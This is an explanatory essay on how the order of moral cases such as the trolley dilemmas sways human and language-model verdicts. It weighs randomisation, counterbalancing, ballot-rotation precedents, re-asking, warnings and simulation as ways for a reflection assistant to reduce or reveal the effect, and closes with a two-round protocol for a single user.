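Order may also affect the judgment of the language model that chooses the sequence. Two studies suggest that it can, although neither gave a model one moral case after another, as the trolley experiments do with people.

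van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models had to say who was at fault and explain why. In one version of the instructions the verdict came first, and in the other the explanation did. Across 100 unaltered dilemmas and four models, 22.8% of verdicts changed between the two versions. When the models judged dilemmas three times with identical instructions, they failed to give the same verdict every time in about 8.3% of cases.

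| Model | Verdicts that changed when the explanation came first | Inconsistent verdicts with identical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 30% | 9.8% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The researchers chose the 100 dilemmas to represent different kinds of verdict equally, so they included more cases where blame was shared or nobody was at fault, and models were least consistent on those cases. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed about as many verdicts (22.5%), so the effect is not specific to order.

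Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. All the models in this study are old by now, however, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested some newer models. They made 126 pairs from existing one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. Each pair set two of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, against each other, and the models had to choose the worse action. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and recorded the model's probability for each answer instead of a single reply.

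The study tested whether the models' choices were transitive. If a model treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should also treat A as worse than C, or its choices can't come from a single ranking. The pairs were divided into six sets of 21, from the most severe actions to the least, which gave 30 comparisons between the two orders across five models. In 26 of the 30, reversing the pairs changed either the ranking of the principles or the places where no consistent ranking was possible. GPT-5.2 was the least affected by order, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same result for one set, and the Llama, Gemini and Grok models for none.

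The figure of 26 out of 30 makes the models look less stable than they may be, because changing a single choice can change a whole ranking. If reversing the order changed each choice independently with a probability of 9%, the chance of at least one change among 21 choices would be

1 − 0.91^21 ≈ 0.86

which is close to 26 out of 30. But some of the actual changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven kinds of wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

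When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results across both orders and all six sets, four of the five models appeared to have clear and similar moral rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A developer who checked only the averages could conclude that a model had stable moral priorities even though its individual choices depended on order.

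These models answered without reasoning first, because the researchers needed the probabilities for the first word of the reply. Reversing a pair also changed which action had the label "1", so the models may have favoured a position or a label. That would differ from the human effect in which reading about Push changes how people see Switch.

### What happens when the model also chooses the questions?

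An assistant that never states a moral verdict may still have to make moral judgments. The AI Reflector had instructions to consider before each reply what remained important but underexplored, so it had to judge which considerations mattered to the policy. If that judgment depends on what came earlier in the conversation, an early answer could influence both the user and the model.

Suppose the woman condemns Push and then Switch. Her first verdict may have made her stricter about the second. After two condemnations, the model may treat individual rights as the central issue and ask more about them, and her answers would then give it further reason to continue. Two moderate order effects could combine this way into a larger one, although a model might also correct the imbalance by asking about the five people who would die. Neither study of language models tested how the models choose questions,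 so both possibilities are speculative.

It may help to give part of the task to a model that wasn't in the conversation, as CONSIDER does when it writes the opposing profile. But that model works from a summary, which can also depend on order. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and others, which found that language models' summaries of people's contributions depended on the order of the input.

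Asking the assistant to check itself has a similar weakness. If a model's verdicts depend on whether it explains itself first, its answer about whether its sequence of questions was fair might depend on that too.

Developers could test part of this without recruiting participants by giving a model two transcripts with the same answers in opposite orders and comparing the questions it asks next. If its questions differed more between the two transcripts than across repeated runs of the same transcript, the order of the answers would be influencing what it asks the user to consider next.

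## Does randomizing the order help?

Randomizing the order prevents a designer's preferences from steering users as a group, but each user's conclusion can still depend on the order she gets. If a reflection assistant tosses a fair coin to decide whether each user starts with Switch or Push, its designer can't pick the order that favours a particular answer, and no default order moves all users the same way. But each user still sees the cases in one order, which can influence her as much as if the designer had chosen it.

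### What a coin toss changes

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. The table compares three ways an assistant could choose the order, assuming its users would respond as those participants did.

| How the assistant chooses | Users who rate the cases the same | Users whose result depends on order |
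|---|---|---|
| Always Switch first | 24% | At least 21 in 100 |
| Always Push first | 45% | At least 21 in 100 |
| A fair coin for each user | 34.5% | At least 21 in 100 |

The coin gives 34.5% because half the users get each order:

0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 45 = 34.5

The last column is the same in every row because the coin flip determines which order a user gets but doesn't affect how she would have responded to the other order.

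The figure of 21 is a minimum because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If 5 users in 100 would rate the cases the same only when Switch came first, then 26 would do so only when Push came first, and order would decide the result for 31. The count also leaves out anyone who would approve of both actions equally in one order and condemn both equally in the other. The 21 is an estimate from 689 people, and the true gap between the orders could plausibly be from about 14 to 28 points.

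Randomizing the order makes a difference for the group. With a million users like these participants, changing the default from Switch first to Push first would add about 210,000 people who treat the two cases alike. A designer who wanted that result could get it without any biased wording. Randomizing removes that option and splits the people whose answers depend on order between both sides, instead of leaving most of them on one.

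The 34.5% figure is halfway between the other two only because the coin is fair, and a coin with different odds would produce a different percentage. Fair odds are easy to defend because they favour neither order, but nothing about the cases makes 34.5% more accurate than either of the other two figures.

Assigning the order by coin flip can also produce uneven groups when there are few users. In a class of ten students, there is about an 11% chance that at least eight will get the same order. Counterbalancing avoids this by giving each order to exactly five students. With a million users, the two methods divide people almost equally well.

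Randomizing also lets developers measure the order effect, which may be its main benefit for them. If their assistant always starts with Switch, they could have millions of users and still not know how large the effect is.

### Why the average is not a verdict without order

Giving each order to half the users does not cancel out the order effects, and the average does not show what people really think. The ratings from the same study, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers are worse, show why.

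| | Push | Switch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when judged first | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Average when judged second | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Average over both orders | 5.35 | 3.7 | 1.65 |

The randomized average for Switch is 3.7, half a point harsher than the 3.2 average among people who read Switch first. The 3.2 is not necessarily the right verdict, but the 3.7 is still affected by order because it combines their ratings with those of people who had just read another case.

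Researchers who counterbalance usually want to know the difference between two conditions, here how much worse people think Push is than Switch. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, work out when the method gives the right answer. They prove that the standard estimate is a weighted average of the difference in first position and the difference in second position:

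D = q × D₁ + (1 − q) × D₂

With equal groups, the weight q is one half, so the trolley figures give

D = 0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.65

This is only approximate, because the ratings of Switch include some from people whose other case was Drop. The first-position difference, D₁, is what researchers would find if each person judged only one case. Counterbalancing recovers it only if D₂ is the same on average, which requires the earlier case to shift ratings of the later one by the same amount in both orders. In second place, the rating of Switch rose by 1.0 and that of Push fell by 0.3, so the difference did not stay at 2.3, as it would have if both had risen by one point.

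Asymmetric transfer therefore doesn't cancel out, and some symmetric transfer doesn't either, because Ho and Min's condition requires the shifts to match in direction as well as size. If each case pulled the other's rating half a point towards its own, Switch would rise and Push would fall, so the difference between their ratings when each came second would be a full point too small.

Even when the condition holds, the order effect cancels out only in the difference between the two cases. If both cases had risen by a point in second place, both averages would be half a point above the first-position ratings. That would matter to a researcher who wanted to know whether people approve of diverting the trolley, and not just how the two cases compare.

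In 1973 the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned against giving the same people several treatments, because exposure to one can alter the effect of another. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, illustrates this with an experiment in which each person takes three drugs and a placebo, 20 minutes apart, with a reaction test after each. Traces of an earlier drug may still be in the body during a later test. He argues that counterbalancing the sequence only partly solves this, because the interference "may not be bidirectional". A strong sedative could distort the test of a mild stimulant taken after it, while the stimulant could wear off too soon to affect a later test of the sedative.

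Greenwald also thought Poulton was too quick to treat single-treatment experiments as the standard. In one of his examples, people react to a signal that always comes after the same delay. They learn when to expect it, so the single delay is itself a context. In his view, researchers should choose the design that resembles the situation they want to draw conclusions about. He argues that because people often read several newspaper columns together, a study of source credibility may be more realistic if participants compare a trustworthy source with an untrustworthy one than if they see only one of them.

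By this standard, developers should first decide which judgment they want to measure. They can use the ratings from first position to learn what people think of a dilemma they meet without warning, or the ratings people give once they have seen all the cases to learn what they think after comparing them. The average over both orders mixes these two judgments, so it doesn't measure either one.

Ho and Min add that researchers usually can't verify in advance that carry-over is symmetric, and they advise against relying on counterbalancing to estimate an average effect. But they accept that the effect of sequence can be worth studying for its own sake. Their example compares pupils who learn an experimental mathematics curriculum before the standard one with pupils who learn it afterwards. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether starting with Push changes people's conclusions can find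 out by randomly assigning the order, without assuming that carry-over is symmetric.

### More orders than anyone can use

Two cases can be ordered in only two ways, but ten can be ordered in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. If a million users each got a random order, only about 24% of the possible orders would appear, and most of those would appear only once. Developers could not compare complete sequences, but they could still compare simpler features, such as which case came first or whether Push came before Switch. Push would come before Switch for about half the users.

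Researchers often use a Latin square to reduce the number of orders. This is a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. Each row gives the order for one group of people, so ten cases need only ten orders, and every case appears equally often in every position. But a square can balance positions without balancing sequences, as Ostrom, Isaac and McCann (1983) point out in *"Pairwise Balanced" Latin Squares Should Always Be Used for Within-Subjects Designs*.

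The table gives two squares for Push (P), Switch (S), Drop (D) and Loop (L). In the cyclic square, the last case in each row moves to the front of the next row.

| Group | Cyclic square | Pairwise balanced square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P S D L | P S L D |
| 2 | L P S D | S D P L |
| 3 | D L P S | D L S P |
| 4 | S D L P | L P D S |

Both squares put every case in every position once. But in the cyclic square, Push comes before Switch in three of the four groups, and always immediately before it. If people's equivalence ratings depended only on which of these two came first, the 2015 figures would imply that

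0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 24 ≈ 40

per cent of users would rate them the same, instead of 34.5%. The developers would have favoured one answer while believing that they had balanced the order. Ostrom and colleagues show that cyclic squares always have some bias of this kind.

In the pairwise balanced square, each case comes before each other case in exactly half the groups and immediately after each other case exactly once. This is a clear improvement, and it requires no extra groups when the number of cases is even. An odd number needs two squares, so nine cases need 18 orders, while ten cases need only 10.

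Some imbalance remains, because no Latin square can fully equalize the distances between cases. These squares also deal only with a simple kind of carry-over, in which each case adds a fixed amount to the next rating. In the Göttingen series, people who started with Push gave lower ratings to all four cases that followed, so its influence may last beyond the next case. Balancing neighbours would not correct for an influence that lasted through the whole conversation.

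Arguments raise another difficulty because some of them presuppose others. A user can't consider whether Loop is a counterexample to the Doctrine of the Double Effect until she knows what the doctrine says. Suppose ten items consist of five arguments and five replies, and each reply has to come somewhere after its argument. The number of possible orders falls to

10! / 2⁵ = 113,400

which is still plenty. But the reply now comes later in every one of them. If the belief-adjustment model is right that the later of two opposing arguments often has more influence, all five replies have an advantage, and no amount of shuffling will remove it.

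In an adaptive conversation, developers can't shuffle most of the order beforehand, but they can randomize the opening case. Because chance assigns the opening before the user has said anything, comparing the final conclusions of users who got different openings estimates the opening's whole effect, including the effect of any different questions it led the assistant to ask. The comparison doesn't show how much the assistant's later choices influenced those conclusions.

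To study order effects, developers could have the assistant list two or three relevant questions at certain points in a conversation and draw one at random. A random number generator should make the draw, because a language model asked to pick "at random" may still favour some questions. The user would lose little if the questions were equally relevant. But the model would still choose which questions to list.

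### Rotating names on ballots

Election officials have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Candidates can gain votes just because their names come first on the ballot, so some places rotate the names to ensure that no candidate is first everywhere. California's system is the best precedent for randomizing an assistant's questions, partly because researchers have measured the effects.

In 1975 the California Supreme Court struck down a rule that listed incumbents first on the ballot, and held that alphabetical order was also unconstitutional. The legislature then introduced a lottery, which Ho and Imai (2008) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Officials put the letters of the alphabet into identical capsules, shake them in a container and draw them one at a time. The order of the letters drawn determines the order of candidates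 for statewide offices in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the name at the top moves to the bottom.

Ho and Imai analysed the results for 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from being listed first rather than in any other position. For primaries, the gain is a share of the votes cast within the party.

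| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Being listed first had no detectable effect for Democrats and Republicans in general elections. In primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose between candidates, everyone gained from being first. Ho and Imai estimate that order might have changed the winner in as many as 7 of the 59 primaries they examined. They attribute the pattern to the effort of reading about each candidate. A voter who knows little may stop at an acceptable name near the top, while a voter who already has a favourite will look for that name. By loose analogy, order may affect moral judgments most when people don't yet have a view.

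Evidence from other places is broadly similar. Meredith and Salant cite an estimate that being listed first adds about one percentage point to a candidate's vote share in elections to the Australian House of Representatives. The Center for Civic Design (2025), which advises election officials, cites a 1998 study of New York City in which the advantage of being listed first exceeded the margin of victory, so the order would probably have decided the outcome without rotation.

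Rotating the order of names on ballots works in elections because only the vote totals decide the result. Suppose two candidates would each get 51% of the vote when listed first and 49% when listed second. A candidate listed first on every ballot would win by two points, but if each were listed first on half the ballots, they would tie. Some voters would still choose the top name, but their choices would offset each other in the total.

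When people reflect for themselves, nobody adds their moral views together. If one woman condemns diverting the trolley because she read Push first, it doesn't help her that another approved because she read Switch first. Rotating the order is therefore a good way to protect public opinion from a popular assistant, but a poor way to protect the person using it.

Even for the total, equal turns in first place don't guarantee equal benefits. Green candidates gained about half a point from being listed first in general elections, while Ho and Imai detected no gain for Democrats or Republicans. Rotating the ballot therefore treats candidates equally but doesn't reproduce the result of an imaginary ballot with no order, just as averaging ratings of Switch across random orders doesn't reproduce the rating it gets when it comes first. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*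 also reports that when voters rank several candidates, ballot design may affect the outcome through patterns in how people fill in their rankings, even if the order is fully random.

How often officials draw lots also matters. California rotates candidates' names for statewide offices but not in local elections, as Miller (2010) notes in *Election by Lottery*. A candidate who does well in the draw for a local race therefore keeps that place on every ballot. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied more than 29,000 Californian local elections from 1995 to 2021 and found that candidates listed first received more votes, even though the order was random. Each candidate had the same chance of being listed first, but the one who was still had an advantage on election day. Developers would create the same problem if they drew one random order before launching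 an assistant and used it for every user. They need a new draw for each person to avoid moving everyone the same way.

A single draw can mislead researchers too. An earlier study reported that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first rather than last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of voters who had registered as Republicans before the election, which the ballot could not have affected. The order was drawn once and then rotated in a fixed sequence across districts, and Bush happened to be first in districts where he was already popular. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, the estimate fell to about one point and was not statistically significant. The Center for Civic Design still gives the advantage as ten points. A developer who rotated question orders by city or by day of the week could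 make the same mistake, because the users in each group may already have differed in their views.

### Is a random order fair?

When candidates have an equal claim to be listed first on a ballot, a lottery is a natural way to be fair. It gives them the same chance and prevents an official from favouring a friend. California orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet. To guard against cheating, state law opens the draw to the public and requires advance notice to the media and the parties. Officials hold the draw after nominations have closed, so parties can't choose candidates whose names suit the new alphabet. Ho and Imai tested the alphabets from 23 elections and concluded that officials had drawn them at random.

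Users of a chatbot can't watch the coin toss, but a company could let an outside auditor count how often each case came first. In 10,000 conversations, a fair coin has a 95% chance of putting Push first between about 4,900 and 5,100 times. This is easier to check than a promise that the designers had no preference, so randomizing can give users better evidence of neutral aims than written instructions can.

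Unlike a candidate, Switch has no claim to be first. The user is the one with something at stake, since she wants a conclusion that she has good reason to accept. Suppose she learns that she condemned diverting the trolley only because a coin toss put Push first. She can't accuse anyone of trying to manipulate her for their own purposes, which is a real improvement on learning that a designer had planned the order. But her verdict still rests on something irrelevant, because the result of a coin toss is no better a reason to condemn an action than a designer's wishes are.

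A defender of randomizing could reply that chance already shapes everyone's moral views, through the teachers they happen to have and the books they happen to read, and that a random question order is just one more accident. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that an assistant have no influence at all. It is less convincing as a reason for not trying to reduce the order effect, because someone may use an assistant precisely to examine views she picked up by accident, and its developers can know about the effect and try to do something about it.

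A random order can also be worse for the user than a chosen one. If people understand Loop better after reading Switch, randomizing gives half of them the more confusing order, and no one benefits from treating the two cases equally. Randomizing can also be worse when an assistant has good reason to ask for the user's own view before presenting an opposing one. It makes most sense when designers have no such reason, or when the question is so divisive that users would suspect any reason they gave. No one has yet shown that either order of Switch and Push leads to better judgments, so randomizing separately for each user is a reasonable default.

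## What else can reduce or reveal the influence of order?

An assistant can sometimes reveal that a user's verdict depends on order, but removing that influence is much harder. In the clearest success, a trial about a cancer drug, extra information made an order effect disappear. In moral cases, the methods researchers have tried either leave part of the effect in place or introduce a new influence on the verdict.

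### Showing the cases together

An assistant can show two cases together and ask about them only after the user has read both. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, and it can change what people prefer. In research from 1994, participants considered two job offers, one that paid them and similar candidates $75,000 each and another that paid them $85,000 but similar candidates $95,000. People who considered one offer at a time tended to rate the equal one higher, but people who saw both tended to prefer the larger salary.

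In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) tried joint evaluation on two trolley cases, Drop with five lives at stake and a version of Switch with only three. Some of their 300 participants read one case and said what they would do. Others imagined standing between two tracks while both emergencies happened at once, with time to flip one switch or neither.

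| Choice | Drop alone | Switch alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the trapdoor (saves five) | 41% | – | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar (saves three) | – | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 59% | 24.5% | 37.2% |

People who approved of both actions could choose only one, and the trapdoor saved two more people, so the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% does not show that most people had come to condemn diverting the boxcar. The share who did nothing is more informative, because they had also declined to divert it. That share rose from 24.5% to 37.2%, which just missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, it rose significantly, from 12.5% to 34.5%, when people were asked what they would do. When they were asked what they should do, it rose from 27% to 35.6%, which was not significant.

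The second experiment also asked people to choose again as if their first choice were no longer available. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to open the trapdoor and 20 to divert the boxcar. In a third experiment, people who each judged only one action gave diverting a higher moral rating than dropping (6.0 against 5.0 out of 10), but those who compared the two leaned slightly towards dropping.

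Barak-Corren and Bazerman think that comparing options makes people look for a principle they can easily state. "Save the most lives" favours the trapdoor, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Only the Doctrine of the Double Effect favours diverting, and few people can put it into words. If this is right, showing the options together steers users away from the doctrine because it is hard to express, which is no evidence that it is false. But the trapdoor also saved more lives than diverting, so the experiments do not show whether people would turn away from diverting if both actions saved five people.

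They do not show that a joint display removes the influence of order either. People still have to read one description before the other, and the picture put Drop on the left and labelled its switch A. Lombrozo's experiment is a closer test. Her participants read both cases before judging either, and they still showed an order effect. A joint display can also create influences unrelated to order. In a 2011 study by Shallow and others, which Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe, people rated pushing, diverting and doing nothing side by side. They rated pushing or doing nothing lower when its death toll was close to that of diverting.

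Seeing everything at once may also make each option harder to understand. Decision aids for patients usually present all treatments together, but Zikmund-Fisher, Angott and Ubel (2011) argue in *The benefits of discussing adjuvant therapies one at a time* for considering hormonal therapy and chemotherapy separately. An assistant that shows cases together should at least ask for a separate verdict on each, so the user doesn't have to choose between them or treat them alike.

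### Going back to the first case

Another method is to ask about the first case again after the user has judged the second. When Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull did this, people who had started with Switch lowered their rating of it, which closed about 40% of the gap between the two orders. The method adds only one question, and it shows the user a change she might not otherwise notice.

In the other order, however, repeating the first case can give false reassurance. A user who judges Push, then Switch, then Push again will probably judge Push the same way both times, as participants in that experiment did, and may conclude that order had no influence on her. But order was most likely to affect her verdict on Switch, which she has never judged without Push in mind. The assistant therefore has to return to both cases, preferably after enough time for the first impression to fade.

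A delay also has drawbacks. Over a week she may read something that changes her mind for a good reason, and the assistant could mistake this for an order effect. She may also remember her earlier rating and repeat it, although a scale with labels only at the ends makes that harder. If the assistant repeats a question without explanation, she may take it as a hint that her first answer was wrong. The assistant can avoid this by saying at the start that it will ask everything twice.

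### Telling people about order effects

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, Aaron Maltais suggested telling philosophers that order tends to change both people's verdicts and the reasons they give for them, then letting the philosophers reconsider. He thought those who changed their positions might only have lacked relevant information, which would not be deeply troubling. Those who kept their positions might be assuming that the tendency affected only other people, or might be unable to escape it even when they tried.

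Schwitzgebel said he did not know what a warning would do. He found it very plausible that it would weaken the order effect, but it might also strengthen the effect by making people try harder to be consistent, which he and Cushman suspected was part of the cause. He added that even if the warning made philosophers' answers stable, those answers could be wrong.

Results described earlier give some reason to doubt that a general warning is enough. Instructions to reflect did not reduce the order effect among philosophers or other academics, and most jurors in the lifeboat study said the first case had not influenced them. However, these studies did not test a warning that specifies the effect and its direction.

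A user who believes the warning may still not know how to correct her verdict. By the rough estimate given earlier for the Göttingen series, order changed the answer of only about half of the people who opposed diverting the train after starting with Push. If everyone in this group learned of the effect and reversed their verdict, about half would reach the answer they would have given in the other order, but the rest would abandon a verdict that did not depend on order.

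Order effects can also differ in direction, as Schwitzgebel mentioned they did in two sets of cases about doing and allowing harm. An assistant can give a specific warning about Switch and Push, but for a pair of cases that nobody has tested, it can say only that order might matter. It should probably give either warning only after the user has recorded her first verdicts, since an earlier warning could change them and leave her with nothing to compare.

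### Letting the user choose

The assistant can list several cases and let the user, rather than the designers, pick where to start. She can then put off a case she finds upsetting or begin with the question she came to discuss. But there is little reason to expect this to weaken the order effect. If seeing Push first makes people notice the killing in Switch, it should do so no matter who chose the order. Participants in the trolley experiments described earlier didn't choose the order, so those experiments don't test this.

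An informed choice is also hard to arrange. Titles alone don't tell the user what she is choosing between, but if the list describes each case well enough for her to choose sensibly, she has already read the cases in the list's order. The first item may also attract more people just by being first, as the first name on a ballot sometimes does, so the designers could still influence where she starts.

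Someone who already has a view might also pick an order that favors it. A person who thinks only the number of deaths matters could begin with Switch, where most people agree with her. Letting users choose also makes the effect of order harder to measure, because those who begin with Push may already have had stricter views. Developers could keep some of the benefit by letting the user choose the first order and having the assistant return to the cases later in a different order.

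### Adding context or a closing summary

Decision aids, which explain treatment options to patients, have to present either the risks or the benefits first, so they have the same difficulty as a reflection assistant. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer an aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent the disease. The researchers varied the order of risks and benefits along with other features of the aid. Women who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than those who learned about the benefits first, so the later information seems to have had more influence. This order effect disappeared among women who also received information about competing health risks.

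*Balancing the Presentation of Information and Options* (Stalmeier, Volk and colleagues, 2012) reviews evidence for international standards on decision aids. It reports that, without the extra information, order also affected how much the women worried about side effects and how impressed they were by the drug's ability to prevent cancer. Those who read the benefits first and the risks last scored higher on knowledge. The order that made women think better of the drug therefore left them knowing less about it, which is a reason not to judge an order only by the opinions it produces.

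The extra information also had a drawback. *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006), an earlier conference abstract apparently about the same trial, reports that women who saw the risks of other serious diseases, such as colon cancer, were less interested in learning more about tamoxifen. The abstract also states the benefit more cautiously, as a decrease in order effects for a number of measures.

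Perhaps the other diseases gave women a standard for judging how large a risk was, so they relied less on whatever they had read last. A reflection assistant could try something similar by adding background facts or further cases. But an added moral case could itself shift the verdict, as Push does, whereas the risk of colon cancer helps a reader judge the size of another risk. The trial shows that developers can test for an order effect and sometimes remove it, but it doesn't show what they should add to a conversation about Switch.

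Another method is a closing summary that puts all the cases or arguments in one table, but the evidence for it is weaker. Stalmeier and colleagues found that more people considered a decision aid balanced when it included a table comparing the options, with between 70% and 96% of users saying so. Only ten of the studies they reviewed had more than ten respondents. These figures also measure whether the information seemed balanced, and a user can find it balanced without knowing what she would have thought after reading it in another order.

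A summary takes little effort to add and can help the user notice that two of her verdicts conflict. But she sees it after she has formed her views, and its rows must also appear in some order. If a language model writes the summary, its content may depend on the order of the conversation too. A summary is therefore a useful addition to the other methods but a poor substitute for asking her again.

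### Rerunning reflection on a simulation

All these methods are limited because one person can't reflect twice from the same starting point. An AI system could avoid this limit by simulating the user's reflection on the cases in many different orders and showing her how often each conclusion came up. Four cases have only 24 possible orders, so the system could try all of them. For ten cases, it could try a large random sample.

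In principle, the simulation could vary much more than the order of cases. A reflection procedure consists of an environment (the time, information and advisers available to a person) and a strategy (how she uses them). The system could vary which philosopher she reads first or when she stops gathering arguments and commits to a view. If every run led to the same conclusion, she would have some reason to trust it.

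This depends on how accurate the simulation is. Nobody can copy a person's mind, so the user would have to rely on a model that predicts her answers. Suppose the model predicts her verdict correctly 90% of the time in either order, with independent errors. If her real verdict is the same in both orders, the two predictions will still disagree with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If her real verdict does depend on order, they will disagree with probability

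0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Now suppose that order decides the verdict for 20 users in 100. The system will report an order effect for about 16 of them and for about 14 of the other 80. Nearly half of its reports will be false, even though its model predicts people's moral verdicts with 90% accuracy.

Running the model many times would average out random errors but not systematic ones. A model that exaggerates her respect for rights will do so in every run. Language models also have order effects of their own, so a difference between two runs might come from the model rather than from her. Developers can check the predictions only for the order she actually went through, but the simulation is useful for predicting her answers in the other orders. They could randomly assign a large group of real people to different orders and see whether the simulated group shows the same differences. That would test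 the average effect well, but a model can get the average right and still be wrong about which people are affected.

Even a perfect simulation would not settle what to do when its results conflict. Suppose the user accepts the Doctrine of the Double Effect in 16 of the 24 orders and rejects it in the other eight. A designer could program the system to report the majority view, but that would mean deciding for the user that every order should count equally. Nor is a large majority of orders obviously a reason to believe the doctrine. The system could instead show the user all the results and ask what she makes of them. Learning that her view depends on which case came first might lead her to judge that one order was better than another. But she may have no settled preference about how to resolve such conflicts, and she might go by her mood or by what her friends think. Her answer could also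 depend on which results she sees first.

Another reading is that her values are under-defined on this question, meaning that nothing about her beliefs or psychology determines which of the two conclusions is hers. This need not be a failure. She may be content to leave the question open, or she may commit to one view and treat it as her own from then on. But she can't leave that decision to the simulation, because the simulation produced the disagreement.

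Agreement between the runs also needs interpreting. Someone determined never to give up the Doctrine of the Double Effect will accept it in every order, because she has ruled out the alternatives in advance. The agreement would show that her conviction is firm, but not that careful thought supports it.

### A protocol for one user and four cases

A developer can build a simple version of these ideas without a simulation. Suppose a user wants to think about Push, Drop, Switch and Loop and agrees to go through them twice.

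1. The assistant draws an order at random. She rates each case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, and writes a sentence giving her reason. The assistant presents no arguments yet.
2. She says which principle, if any, explains her verdicts.
3. At least a week later, she judges the cases again in the reverse order without seeing her earlier answers, and again states a principle.
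4. The assistant tells her about order effects and shows her both sets of answers. It marks a verdict as unsettled if it crossed the neutral point or moved by two points or more.
5. She can explain any change. If she thinks she learned something, the assistant records the reason and offers to check later, in a third order, whether the new verdict holds.

Reversing the first order is better than drawing a second one at random, because it guarantees that each case in every pair comes before the other in exactly one of the two rounds. The table shows invented answers from a user whose first order was Push, Drop, Switch, Loop.

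| Case | First round | Second round | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 6 | 6 | Same verdict |
| Drop | 6 | 5 | Same verdict, slightly milder |
| Switch | 5 | 3 | Unsettled |
| Loop | 5 | 5 | Same verdict |

After the first round, she condemned all four actions and concluded that nobody may kill one person to save several. After the second, she accepted Switch and adopted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which explains why she still condemned the other three. Only her rating of Switch changed much, but her principle changed with it. The assistant should therefore report that her verdict on Switch and her choice of principle are unsettled, and it can add that she condemned the other three actions both times.

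The protocol can't show that order caused the change, because people also change their answers for no particular reason. If she had a 10% chance of doing so on each case, the chance of at least one such change among four cases would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A third of users would then see an "unsettled" mark even if order had no influence on them. The mark would still be fair, since a verdict that changes for no reason isn't settled, but the assistant shouldn't describe the change as an order effect. To estimate how much order contributes, developers could give some users the same order in both rounds and compare how often they change their verdicts with how often other users do.

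Asking the questions again a week later in a different order can also miss an order effect. The user may remember her first answers, or Push may still be influencing her. She has tried only two of the 24 possible orders, so matching verdicts show only that her answers did not differ between those two.

Of the four standards for an assistant, the protocol meets the standard of neutral aims, because the first order is random and a fixed rule determines the second. It can meet the standard of endorsement if she still accepts the procedure after seeing both sets of answers. It does not meet the strict standard of foresight, because the assistant can predict that starting with Push will probably make her judge Switch more harshly in the first round. It does not guarantee robustness either, but it does test for it, and she is told about any failures.

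The protocol requires eight judgments instead of four and a wait of at least a week, and it may not answer the person's original question. She can leave the question open if she is exploring her views. But if she has to decide by Friday whether to consent to a relative's operation, she may have to act on an unsettled verdict, with no help from the protocol beyond knowing that it is unsettled.
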